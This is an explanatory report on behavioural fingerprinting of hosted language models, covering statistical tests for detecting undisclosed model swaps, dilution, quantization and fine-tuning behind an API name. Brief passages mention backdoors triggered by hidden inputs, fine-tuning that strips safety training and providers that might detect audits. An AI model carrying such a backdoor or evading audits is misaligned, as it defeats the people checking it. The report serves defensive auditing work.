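# Behavioural fingerprinting of pre-trained and third-party AI models for supply-chain monitoring

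## What a behavioural fingerprint is and what it can be asked

A behavioural fingerprint is a statistical record of how an AI model answers a chosen set of questions. To recognise the model, whoever keeps the record can question it again later, or question a model sold elsewhere under the same name, and compare the answers. Most of the models at issue are large language models, which continue a text piece by piece. Their behaviour depends on their weights, the billions of numbers set during training. A customer who reaches a model over the internet never sees the weights. A probe is a prompt sent to learn about the model rather than to use its answer, and the baseline is the first fingerprint on record.

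A fingerprint uses traits the model already has, whereas a watermark is one that developers add deliberately, often by modifying the weights (*AdaptPrint*, 2026). A buyer has no say in how the developer trains the model, so fingerprinting is usually the only one of the two available.

### What stands behind a model's name

An organisation that did not train its own model can get one in three ways. It can download the weights from a repository such as Hugging Face, if the developer has released them, and run them on its own machines. It can send requests to the developer's own service. Or it can go through a third party. This may be a cloud company such as Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models; a specialist host that runs openly released weights on its own hardware; or a reseller or gateway that forwards requests. The gateway OpenRouter gives access to more than 60 providers and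 500 models, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). A customer of any hosted service has only an endpoint, which is a network address and a model name.

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists what can change behind a model's public name: the weights, the system prompt (standing instructions that the provider places ahead of the customer's text), document retrieval tools, filters against misuse, sampling settings, the serving software, the hardware and the routing of requests. Providers update these on their own schedules, often without changing the name. Two customers can also get different configurations at the same moment, because providers release updates gradually, run trials on part of their traffic and apply different policies by region or account.

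Much of this is ordinary maintenance, but a host can also save money by changing the model it serves. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a host that advertises the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 but serves the 70-billion-parameter one. A subtler way to save is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. The model then needs less memory and often runs faster, but its behaviour shifts slightly.

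Hashing checks the identity of a downloaded file exactly and with little computation. A hash function turns the file into a short string, and changing even one bit gives a different string. If the string matches the one the developer published, the file is the developer's, provided the published string is genuine, which is the problem that file signing addresses. The customer of a hosted service has no file to hash. A hash of the weights published by the provider wouldn't help much, because it would leave out the system prompt, the filters and everything else on the list, and the customer could not check that those weights had produced the answer on the screen.

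Ristea and Mavroudis compare model names to branches in Git, the system programmers use to store successive versions of code. A branch name moves to newer versions as they arrive, whereas a commit is named by a hash that always refers to the same version. Auditors and researchers often treat model names like commit hashes, even though the model behind a name can change. Audits of live services found that the version identifiers providers return with each answer have not solved this problem. Attestation could solve it by having secure hardware sign a statement of which software and weights produced an answer, but this requires the provider's participation. If the provider doesn't participate, the customer has to rely on the model's behaviour.

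The idea of monitoring a service's behaviour for this purpose goes back to Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, when the services were mostly classifiers of speech, text and images. *How Did the Model Change?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) found significant shifts between 2020 and 2021 in 12 of 36 pairings of a commercial service with a dataset. An earlier version of that work, *Did the Model Change?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2021), traced part of a 7% fall in the accuracy of IBM's speech recognition to the new model's tendency to misclassify "four" as "five". *HAPI* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022), a later and larger collection of 1.76 million predictions, showed why accuracy alone is a poor way to detect change. On one set of spoken digits, IBM's accuracy rose by 4% while 20.6% of its predictions changed. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou,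 2023) made the subject widely known. It tested whether the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models could identify prime numbers. GPT-4 fell from 84.0% to 51.1% correct, and GPT-3.5 rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's fall is weak evidence of a lost ability, because the June version had stopped reasoning step by step and called almost every number composite, which scores about 50% on a test where half the numbers are prime. OpenAI openly offered the two versions as different snapshots, so the study measured how much an update can change behaviour and did not detect an undisclosed update.

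### Three questions

A customer who compares fingerprints may want to know whether a model is the same one it tested last month (change), whether it is the one the seller advertises (identity), or which earlier model it was made from (lineage). A tool that works well for one of these questions may be useless for another.

Change detection compares an endpoint with its own past, so it needs no outside reference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart and through the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Researchers disagree about what should count as a change. Chauvin and colleagues include new graphics processors or a new version of the serving software, arguing that any systematic difference can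 break an application or spoil a replication. Ristea and Mavroudis regard variation in the infrastructure as noise that a fingerprint should tolerate. Chauvin and colleagues' definition suits a bank that has to reproduce its results exactly, but it is too broad for a customer who only wants to know about new weights.

Testing a model's identity requires reference answers known to come from the genuine model, taken from the developer's own service or a local copy. Cai and colleagues formalise the test. For a prompt *x*, the advertised model gives each possible answer *y* some probability, P_spec(*y*|*x*), and the auditor tests whether the endpoint's probabilities are the same. Serving another model on every request is called substitution, and doing so on only a fraction of requests is called dilution. Under dilution, the customer sees a mixture, *p*·P_spec + (1 − *p*)·P_alt, which gets harder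 to distinguish from the advertised model as *p*, the share of requests that model serves, approaches 1. Change detection does not help if the endpoint has served the wrong model from the start, because its answers will still match its own baseline.

Sometimes the customer has no particular claim to check and wants to know which of many known models is answering. Asking the model is unreliable. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) list 14 models that gave a wrong name or maker, including a Google Gemma model that claimed to be GPT-3 and an Alibaba Qwen model that named DeepMind as its maker. They instead look for probes whose answers differ as much as possible between models but stay much the same for any one model, whatever its system prompt or sampling settings.

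Lineage matters when, for instance, an audit finds a flaw in a widely used model and an organisation has to work out which of its other models inherited it. Most derived models come from fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples and takes much less computing than the original training. A fine-tuned model's answers tend to stay close to its parent's, and *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) uses this to test for descent. The test gives the suspected descendant and its supposed parent the same random prompts and counts how often they agree on the next word or word fragment. It avoids prompts that any model would finish the same way, such as "To be or not to", but unrelated models still agree on some others, so no fixed percentage of agreement proves descent. The test also measures how often the suspected descendant agrees with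 unrelated control models, and it reports descent only if agreement with the supposed parent is significantly higher than with every control.

Suppose a host fine-tunes Llama 3.1 8B, a small openly released model from Meta, on a single conversation. Chauvin and colleagues built variants like this, and their change detector is meant to flag them. A lineage test must ignore the same change and still report that the model descends from Llama. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes tools of both kinds. ESF picks out the positions in an answer that react most to tampering, while LLMPrint searches for word preferences that survive both quantization and fine-tuning. A buyer who wants to monitor an endpoint should therefore ask what a vendor's "robust" fingerprint is robust to, because it may well ignore the very changes the buyer is worried about. Whether a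 lightly altered copy still counts as "the advertised model" is an identity question, and the answer depends on what the seller promised.

### What a customer can see, and how tests go wrong

A language model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(*i*, T) = exp(*z_i* / T) / Σ_j exp(*z_j* / T)

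T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is. If there are only two candidate tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a probability of 73% at temperature 1 and 88% at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token. A log probability, or logprob, is the logarithm of a token's probability at temperature 1.

Some services return logprobs along with the text, which gives the tester several exact numbers per token instead of just the chosen token. Seeing only the text is black-box access, seeing token probabilities as well is grey-box access, and seeing the weights is white-box access. Someone who has downloaded a model has all three, but access to hosted models varies. Cai and colleagues found that in March 2025 OpenAI and DeepSeek returned the 20 most likely tokens with their logprobs, while Anthropic, Mistral, Amazon's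 Bedrock and the host Nebius returned none. Such lists go out of date quickly, since Chauvin and colleagues were collecting logprobs from 36 Nebius endpoints later that year. On OpenRouter, they got logprobs from 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded, or 23%. A model's weights are far better evidence of its lineage than its answers are. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) attributes this to stability, because weights don't change between requests and outputs do.

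Because outputs vary, every test will sometimes be wrong. Its false-positive rate is how often it flags a model that nobody has changed or replaced, and a false negative is a real change that it misses. Even with a false-positive rate of 1%, a test that runs every hour will raise about 88 false alarms a year. False alarms also do more harm for some questions than for others. Nikolić and colleagues point out that wrongly finding that one model descends from another can lead to a lawsuit or make a team retrain a model unnecessarily.

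Researchers often summarise a test's performance with AUROC, the probability that the test gives a randomly chosen changed model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1. Because AUROC averages over every possible alarm threshold, a test with a good AUROC can still raise too many false alarms at the threshold used in practice.

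### Why identical requests get different answers

In practice, the same prompt sent to the same weights can return different answers even when the temperature is set to zero.

The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model performs a huge number of additions per token. The discrepancies are usually too small to matter, but when the two highest-scoring tokens are almost tied, a discrepancy can swap their order, and the rest of the output then continues from a different token.

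Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, attributes changes in the order of the additions from one request to the next to batching. A server handles many customers' requests together, and its kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic, split up their sums differently for batches of different sizes. Batch size depends on traffic, so one customer's answer depends on how busy the server is. Horace He rejects the common explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, because repeating the same multiplication on the same processor 1,000 times gives results that match in every bit. In He's test, a large Qwen model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses agreed for the first 102 tokens, then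 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". With kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical, but in a speed test on a smaller model the job took 42 seconds instead of 26.

Hardware also causes variation, since a large provider may spread requests over several types of processor. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran seven test multiplications through NVIDIA's standard library on three of the company's processor types, and none gave identical bits on all three. They also found a cause unrelated to arithmetic. The template that wraps each prompt for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so runs on either side of midnight sent the model different text, and outputs diverged for up to 37.6% of prompts for that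 reason alone. The same problem could affect anyone who compares this month's answers with last month's.

Caching can also change a model's output, even on a server that handles one request at a time. Servers save work by storing their calculations for the start of a prompt and reusing them when another prompt starts the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) compared reuse with fresh calculation on 80 multi-step tasks. With reuse switched off, repeated runs matched in every token and every logprob. Switching it on changed the course of 37.4% of the tasks for a small Qwen model at 16 bits per weight, and 82.5% when the weights were quantized to four bits.

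A customer cannot see the batch size, the processor or the state of the cache, so one differing answer is not evidence that the model has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that in the 2023 study of ChatGPT, the same version gave a different answer when asked again 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. The variation does follow a pattern, however. When Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" over two weeks, the logprob of each token varied around a steady average. A baseline therefore has to include many answers to the same probe, enough to show how much an unchanged model varies.

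## How two samples of answers are compared

Suppose a customer uses "flip a coin" as a probe. At the baseline the model answers "heads" 90 times in 100, and a month later 70 times in 100. If the model hasn't changed, the best estimate of the chance of heads is the pooled one, 160 in 200 or 80%. The gap between two samples of 100 then has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 × 2/100), or about 0.057. The observed gap of 0.20 is about 3.5 times the standard error. The p-value, which is the probability that an unchanged model would produce a gap at least that big in either direction, is about 0.0004.

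The percentages are the same with 9 heads in 10 and then 7 in 10, but these samples give almost no evidence of a real difference. If the 20 answers, 16 heads and 4 tails, are written on cards, shuffled and dealt into two piles of ten, the heads split 8 and 8 in 42% of deals. In the other 58% they split at least as unevenly as 9 and 7, so the exact two-sided p-value is 0.58. The result of the comparison depends on how often each answer occurs and how many answers the customer has collected. Detecting a gap half as wide takes roughly four times as many answers.

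### The general procedure

Most probes call for longer answers than one word, but the steps are the same:

1. Fix the prompts and every setting the customer controls, such as the temperature and the maximum length of an answer.
2. Sample several answers to each prompt, both from the endpoint and from whatever it is to match (its own baseline or a reference).
3. Turn the answers into objects that a computer can compare, such as strings of tokens, lists of numbers or single scores.
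4. Compute one number for the distance between the two samples.
5. Work out how often chance alone would produce a distance that large if both samples came from the same distribution, and reject that assumption if the probability is below a threshold chosen beforehand, usually 5%.

Statisticians call the assumption in the last step the null hypothesis. A test's power is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when the two distributions differ.

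*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the auditing of language models this way. Its test needs only samples of text from each side, so it works with black-box access, and it can be used to check both a model's identity and whether the model has changed.

The third step is difficult because a language model can give so many different answers. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 25 prompts with answers of 50 tokens allow more than 10²⁵⁶ combinations of prompt and answer. Two samples of a few hundred answers may have none in common, even if they come from the same model. Counting identical answers, which was enough for the coin, then can't show whether the samples differ, so the test needs a measure of partial similarity.

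### Maximum mean discrepancy

A kernel is a function that takes two answers and returns a number for how similar they are. Given a kernel *k*, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the similarity within each sample with the similarity between them:

MMD = E[*k*(*y*, *y′*)] + E[*k*(*w*, *w′*)] − 2 E[*k*(*y*, *w*)]

Here *y* and *y′* are two answers from one distribution, *w* and *w′* are two from the other, and E is the average over random draws. If the distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. The MMD is positive if answers resemble others from their own distribution more than they resemble answers from the other distribution.

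Gao and colleagues recommend the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token:

*k*(*y*, *w*) = Σ_i 1{*y_i* = *w_i*}

The coin example has one position. Two baseline answers agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, two later answers agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and a baseline answer and a later answer agree with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. The MMD is 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08.

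With the Hamming kernel, the MMD equals the sum, over every position and every token, of the squared difference in how often the token appears there. It therefore misses differences that lie only in how tokens are combined. If one model answers "red car" half the time and "blue bus" the other half, and another answers "red bus" and "blue car" equally often, the MMD is zero even though the models never give the same answer. Given enough samples, a kernel that counts only exact matches or one that counts all shared substrings will detect any difference, but both do worse than the Hamming kernel with few samples. On Wikipedia prompts, the exact-match kernel detected quantized or watermarked versions in 4% to 5% of trials, about as often as a test that rejects at random, while the Hamming kernel detected them in 79% to 100%.

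### Energy distance

The Hamming kernel treats "The capital is Paris" and "Paris is the capital" as almost entirely different. An alternative is to run each answer through an embedding model, which converts text into a list of numbers (a point in space) such that similar texts usually land close together. The energy distance, which the statistician Gábor Székely introduced, then compares distances between points:

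D = 2 E‖*X* − *Y*‖ − E‖*X* − *X′*‖ − E‖*Y* − *Y′*‖

*X* and *X′* are embedded answers from one sample, and *Y* and *Y′* are from the other. The energy distance is large when points lie farther from the other sample than from their own. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that uses this distance and fingerprints hosted models every few hours. It computes the distance for each prompt separately and adds the results. Each fingerprint takes 800 requests, with answers of a few tokens each.

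To apply the formula to the coin, put heads at 0 and tails at 1. A baseline answer and a later one differ with probability 0.34, two baseline answers with probability 0.18, and two later ones with probability 0.42. The energy distance is 2 × 0.34 − 0.18 − 0.42 = 0.08, the same as the MMD. *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2012) proves that, for a broad class of distance measures, the energy distance is an MMD with a kernel built from the distance. The main choice is therefore what should count as similar. Comparing tokens by position detects small changes of wording, while an embedding may be less sensitive to these and respond more to changes of content.

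### Turning a distance into a p-value

Two samples from an unchanged model also differ by chance, so a distance of 0.08 does not by itself show that the model has changed. The permutation test estimates how large a distance chance alone would produce. It works like the shuffled cards in the coin example. The test pools the two samples of answers to each prompt, deals them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recomputes the distance. It repeats this several hundred times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles in which the distance is at least as large as the distance between the original samples. The usual convention counts the original arrangement as one of the shuffles, so the p-value cannot be zero.

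The method assumes that the answers are interchangeable if nothing has changed, but it needs no theory of how language models produce text. Answers collected in the same busy hour may violate this assumption because they share the effects of the server's load. Shuffling would break up that pattern, so the test would underestimate how much an unchanged endpoint varies from day to day. Spreading the baseline's requests over several days reduces the problem.

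An auditor who has a copy of the genuine model can instead repeatedly draw pairs of samples from it and record the distance between the two samples in each pair. Gao and colleagues used this method with 1,000 simulated pairs for most of their experiments. They also tried permutations on two models, and the two methods had similar power.

### What Model Equality Testing can detect

In the main laboratory experiment, Gao and colleagues compared five Mistral and Llama models at full precision with altered versions: three with less precise weights and one with a watermark in its output. The models continued 25 random Wikipedia snippets in five languages, at temperature 1 and for up to 50 tokens. With an average of 10 answers per prompt, or 250 from each version, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4% at a 5% threshold.

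Detection rates varied widely around the median. The test detected 8-bit quantization in every trial with Llama 3 70B but in only 8% of trials with Llama 3.1 8B. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, it detected the 4-bit version in 12% of trials and the 8-bit version in 6%, the same rate at which it flagged the unaltered model. Detection also depended on the prompts. In one comparison, the test detected 8-bit quantization every time when the snippets were in French but only 11% of the time when they were in English. A customer cannot know in advance which prompts will be sensitive to an unknown change, which is a reason to use a variety of them.

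The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples with a small learning rate. After one pass through the data (42 training steps), the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the training examples were computer code and the probes were Wikipedia snippets.

The test has to work on characters instead of tokens when it compares models with different vocabularies, which lowers its power. It still detected every replacement of one model by another from a different family. It did less well within the Llama family. Its power was 53% when the reference was Llama 3.1 70B and the endpoint served Llama 3.1 8B, a swap that would save a host money.

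More answers can make up for much of this. For Llama 3 8B, again with characters compared, raising the number of answers per prompt from 10 to 50 increased the power to detect 4-bit quantization from 38% to 100%, and 8-bit quantization from 30% to 96%. Audits of commercial endpoints with 10 answers per prompt cost less than a dollar each in 2024, and audits with 50 would have cost less than five dollars. Gao and colleagues then surveyed live Llama endpoints with the same test.

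### The rank-based uniformity test

A customer who can run the genuine model locally can get the probability of every token as well as samples of its text. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses those probabilities, so it needs only one request per prompt.

The auditor sends a prompt once to the service and 100 times to the local copy, then scores all 101 answers. At each position in an answer, the local copy ranks its whole vocabulary from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens. An answer containing only top-ranked tokens scores zero, and unusual wording scores higher. Of the five scores tested, including the plain log probability, this one best separated altered models from originals.

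If the service is honest, its answer is simply one more draw from the distribution that produced the 100 local answers, so it is equally likely to land anywhere among them. Its position, as a fraction between 0 and 1, is

*r* = (number of local answers with a lower score + *U* × number with the same score) / 100

where *U* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. Over many prompts the values of *r* should be uniform, meaning that they spread evenly between 0 and 1. A model that picks unlikely tokens too often will produce too many values near 1, and one that is too predictable will produce too many near 0. The Cramér–von Mises test measures the unevenness by sorting the *n* values and comparing each with its place in a perfectly even spread:

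ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ_i ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*_(*i*))²

If the values from 100 prompts were evenly spread, the smallest would be 0.005, the next 0.015, and so on. The test rejects if ω² is above the threshold that uniformly distributed values would exceed 5% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues used prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, so that an audit would look like ordinary traffic. A dishonest provider that recognised an audit could send its prompts to the genuine model. The researchers did not check whether a provider could still recognise their audit.

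Their experiments covered dilution as well as substitution. They varied the share of answers that came from the altered model from none to all, measured power at each share and took the average. A test that flagged 5% of endpoints at random would score 0.05 on this scale. For quantized models the scores were:

| Altered model | Rank-based test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
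| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

The rank-based test did better on all three 4-bit models, but it was no better than chance on 8-bit Mistral and Gemma. A third method, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, used the same scores but pooled them across prompts instead of ranking each answer against others to the same prompt. It scored 0.017 on the 4-bit Gemma. Some prompts get much more predictable answers than others, and that variation probably masked the effect of quantization.

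To test detection of harmful fine-tuning, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B for five passes over 500 examples from BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions and answers. The rank-based test detected the change within the first pass and had higher power than the other two methods throughout. It did the same for models trained on 500 harmless instructions. Hidden system prompts meant to switch off a model's safety training were easier to detect, and the rank-based test scored 0.858 to 0.895 on them, compared with 0.753 to 0.816 for MMD. To test detection of full replacement, the researchers paired five open models of 2 to 11 billion parameters, with each in turn as the advertised model. The rank-based test again had the highest power.

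The comparison with MMD was fair in allowing both methods 100 requests to the service, but the rank-based test spread its requests over 100 prompts and drew 10,000 local answers, while MMD had 10 prompts with 10 answers each. Gao and colleagues had found that MMD gains power from more prompts when the number of answers grows in proportion, and gains slightly from a larger reference sample. The rank-based test's lead is therefore clearest for an auditor who can send few requests but has plenty of local computing power. The test cannot be used on closed models such as GPT or Claude, because outsiders cannot download their weights.

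### Testing again and again

A threshold of 5% limits false positives for one comparison. A customer who makes 20 independent comparisons with an unchanged model has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false positive. The chance of a false positive also rises within a single comparison if the customer recalculates the p-value as answers come in and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments, notes that someone who could collect data forever would be certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually. In its simulations, the false-positive rate had more than doubled by 10,000 observations.

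Lowering the threshold helps only if the customer knows beforehand how many times it will check. Monitoring has no planned end, so statisticians have developed a measure of evidence that stays valid however often anyone checks it. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains it as the winnings of someone who bets against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if that hypothesis is true.

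To simplify the coin example, we assume that the baseline probability of heads is known to be exactly 0.9. A bettor who suspects that it has dropped to 0.7 starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.778 after each heads and by 0.3/0.1 = 3 after each tails. If nothing has changed, the expected multiplier is 0.9 × 0.778 + 0.1 × 3 = 1, so the game is fair. If the probability really is 0.7, the stake tends to grow. A run of 20 answers with 14 heads and 6 tails turns the stake of 1 into 21.6.

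The customer may reject the null hypothesis as soon as the stake reaches 1/α, where α is the false-positive rate it will accept, so a 5% rate requires a stake of 20. In a fair game that starts with a stake of 1, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20; if it were higher, a bettor who stopped on reaching 20 would make money on average. This result, Ville's inequality, holds however long the game runs, so the customer can check the stake after every answer and stop at any time. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), a paper on survey experiments, compared ordinary p-values with an anytime-valid test in 1,000 simulations with no real effect, testing after every 10 respondents from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary p-values produced far too many false positives, while the anytime-valid test's false-positive rate stayed below 5%.

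Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built such a game for language models. Both versions of a model answer the same prompt, and a scoring program rates each answer between 0 and 1 for some behaviour, such as toxicity. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier answers, places the bet, and the stake W changes as follows:

W_t = W_{t−1} × (1 + φ(*b*) − φ(*b′*)) / exp(ε)

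Here *b* and *b′* are the scores of the old and new versions. If their distributions are the same, φ(*b*) and φ(*b′*) are equal on average and the bettor gains nothing. The tolerance ε shrinks the stake a little at each step, so the stake grows in the long run only if the difference is larger than ε.

The researchers removed the safety training from Llama 3 8B by fine-tuning and saved ten versions along the way. With the tolerance, ε, set to zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and it flagged the unaltered model in fewer than 5% of runs. The researchers also showed how to choose ε. In a test of translation quality, they set it to the difference caused by changing the prompting style, and the test then needed only about 100 samples to distinguish Llama 3 from a model that specialises in many languages. This kind of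 test can miss any change that does not affect the chosen score. Richter and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger.

An e-value can also come from a p-value, for instance by the formula *e* = 1/(2√*p*). The coin's *p* of 0.0004 becomes an e-value of 25, and the *p* of 0.58 becomes 0.66. The conversion weakens the evidence, because a *p* of 0.05 becomes only 2.2, well short of 20. In Stability Monitor, Leshin and colleagues compare each new fingerprint with the baseline by a permutation test and use e-value methods to accumulate evidence from the successive p-values. They do not specify the rule for combining them, and the choice of rule matters. Multiplying the e-values is safe if each p-value is valid whatever the earlier ones were, a condition set out in *Admissible online closed testing must employ e-values*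 (2024). Comparisons with a single baseline may not meet this condition, since an unusual baseline will push all the later p-values down together. *E-values* (2019) shows that averaging is a simple way to merge e-values. The average is still an e-value even when the e-values depend on one another, but that alone does not make it valid to stop testing at any time.

### What a rejection means

When one of these tests rejects, the customer has evidence that the two distributions differ, but the cause could be anything that affects the output. Gao and colleagues' test detected a change of temperature from 1 to 0.5 in every trial, but a customer could not have distinguished this from a change of weights by the p-value alone. When Zhu and colleagues ran MMD on Mistral 7B as served by Hugging Face, it rejected every time, apparently because the service left out the space at the start of each answer.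 A missing first character shifts all the others by one position, which badly distorts a position-by-position comparison. With the space restored, the rejection rate fell to 21%.

Honest hosts also differ in settings such as default temperature, system prompt and repetition penalty, so a test against one reference configuration can reject an endpoint that serves the advertised weights. Gao and colleagues made a small allowance for this in their survey by accepting either of two numerical precisions. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, goes much further and sets its alarm threshold high enough to accept 16 to 19 legitimate configurations of each model. When the company recalibrated its own adaptations of MMD and the rank-based test in the same way, neither detected a 10% dilution with 200 requests. This is unsurprising for MMD. If a tenth of the answers come from a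 substitute, the frequencies shift by a tenth as much as under full substitution, and because MMD squares those shifts, it falls to a hundredth of its full-substitution value.

API-TAIL therefore looks for individual odd answers. It measures how unlikely each answer is under a local copy of the advertised model, relative to the level expected for the copy's own answers, and expresses the excess in standard deviations. It chooses the temperature that centres these scores on zero, which removes most of the effect of a host's settings because they shift all answers together. It then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations above the expected level. On 26 honest endpoints, the false-positive rate never exceeded 6.9%. Against a 10% dilution, 200 requests gave a power of at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous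 version of the same Qwen model, power was zero even with 400 requests.

A rejection also does not show whether the difference matters to the customer. Gao and colleagues compared the MMD between versions of a model with the gap in their scores on a set of programming problems. The two were moderately related, with an R² of 0.39, and some versions that differed from the original solved more problems than it did. The researchers suggest that a person read the answers when the distance is large, especially for tasks where no program can check whether an answer is right.

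## Experiments that plant a known change

To find out what a test can detect, researchers alter a model and run the test on the original and the altered copy. They know which comparisons involve a change, so they can count the test's mistakes exactly, which a customer watching a live endpoint can't do.

The simplest change to plant is replacing one model with another. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compared text samples by style and word choice, which was enough to distinguish among five OpenAI models and Meta's Llama 3 70B. Most updates to a hosted model are probably much subtler, so a harder test is to alter the model only slightly.

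### The TinyChange benchmark

Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, which takes an open model and produces 58 altered copies of it. There are five kinds of change, and within each kind the strength doubles from one copy to the next:

| Change | What it does | Weakest | Strongest | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains all the weights further | 1 step | 512 steps | 10 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Trains a small addition to the weights | 1 step | 512 steps | 10 |
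| Pruning by size | Sets the smallest weights to zero | 1 in 1,024 | All | 11 |
| Random pruning | Sets randomly chosen weights to zero | 1 in 1,024 | All | 11 |
| Noise | Adds a random number to every weight | Standard deviation 0.00003 | Standard deviation 1 | 16 |

Each fine-tuning step adjusts the model using a single real conversation between a user and GPT-4. The researchers chose these conversations because they resemble what such models already write, which makes the change realistic and hard to notice.

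The study applied TinyChange to five models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, producing 290 altered copies. It compared each copy with its original 1,000 times, and each original with itself 1,000 times. Each comparison used ten answers per prompt from each side. The AUROC measures how well a test separates the two sets of results.

The benchmark's changes range from pruning at full strength, which deletes the whole model and which any test should detect, to a single step of fine-tuning, which barely moves the weights. An AUROC averaged over all the copies therefore depends on the benchmark's mix of easy and hard cases. It is useful for ranking tests on the same copies, but it does not predict how often a test will detect a real update.

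### Logprob tracking

Chauvin and colleagues designed TinyChange to evaluate their own method, logprob tracking, which needs grey-box access. It works as follows:

1. Send the endpoint the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output, along with the logprobs of the likeliest tokens. Services that provide logprobs return between 5 and 20 of them.
2. Repeat the request, for example ten times at the baseline and ten times later.
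3. If a token appears in some lists but is missing from another, give it the lowest logprob in that other list. Its true value cannot be higher than that.
4. Average each token's logprob over the baseline requests, and again over the later ones.
5. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all *n* tokens:

S = (1/*n*) Σ_i |*a_i* − *b_i*|

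6. Use a permutation test to find out how often chance alone would produce an S this large.

Suppose two tokens have average logprobs of −1.20 and −2.50 at the baseline, and −1.26 and −2.41 later. S is then (0.06 + 0.09)/2 = 0.075. This is strong evidence of a change if an unchanged endpoint's averages typically move by 0.01, but no evidence if they typically move by 0.1.

A one-letter prompt can reveal a change made for an unrelated purpose because fine-tuning and quantization usually alter weights throughout the model, and the output for almost any prompt depends on those weights. The logprobs of the first token then shift slightly, even when the most likely token stays the same. In principle, this lets the method detect a backdoor without knowing the trigger, since the training that installs the backdoor also changes the response to "x". Longer prompts helped very little. Among 16 prompts,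 the longest had 33 tokens and gave an AUROC only about one percentage point higher than the shortest.

The logprobs in the laboratory test would have been unrealistically steady without the random variation of a busy server. The researchers therefore shuffled the 16 prompts into a batch with 48 random requests from other users' conversations for each sample.

The experiments compared logprob tracking with two tests that use only the model's text output. One was Model Equality Testing with the Hamming kernel. The other compared accuracy on each of 100 multiple-choice abstract algebra questions from MMLU, a widely used examination for language models, so it could detect a model that got the same total score by answering different questions correctly.

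| Test | AUROC | 95% interval | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| MMLU algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

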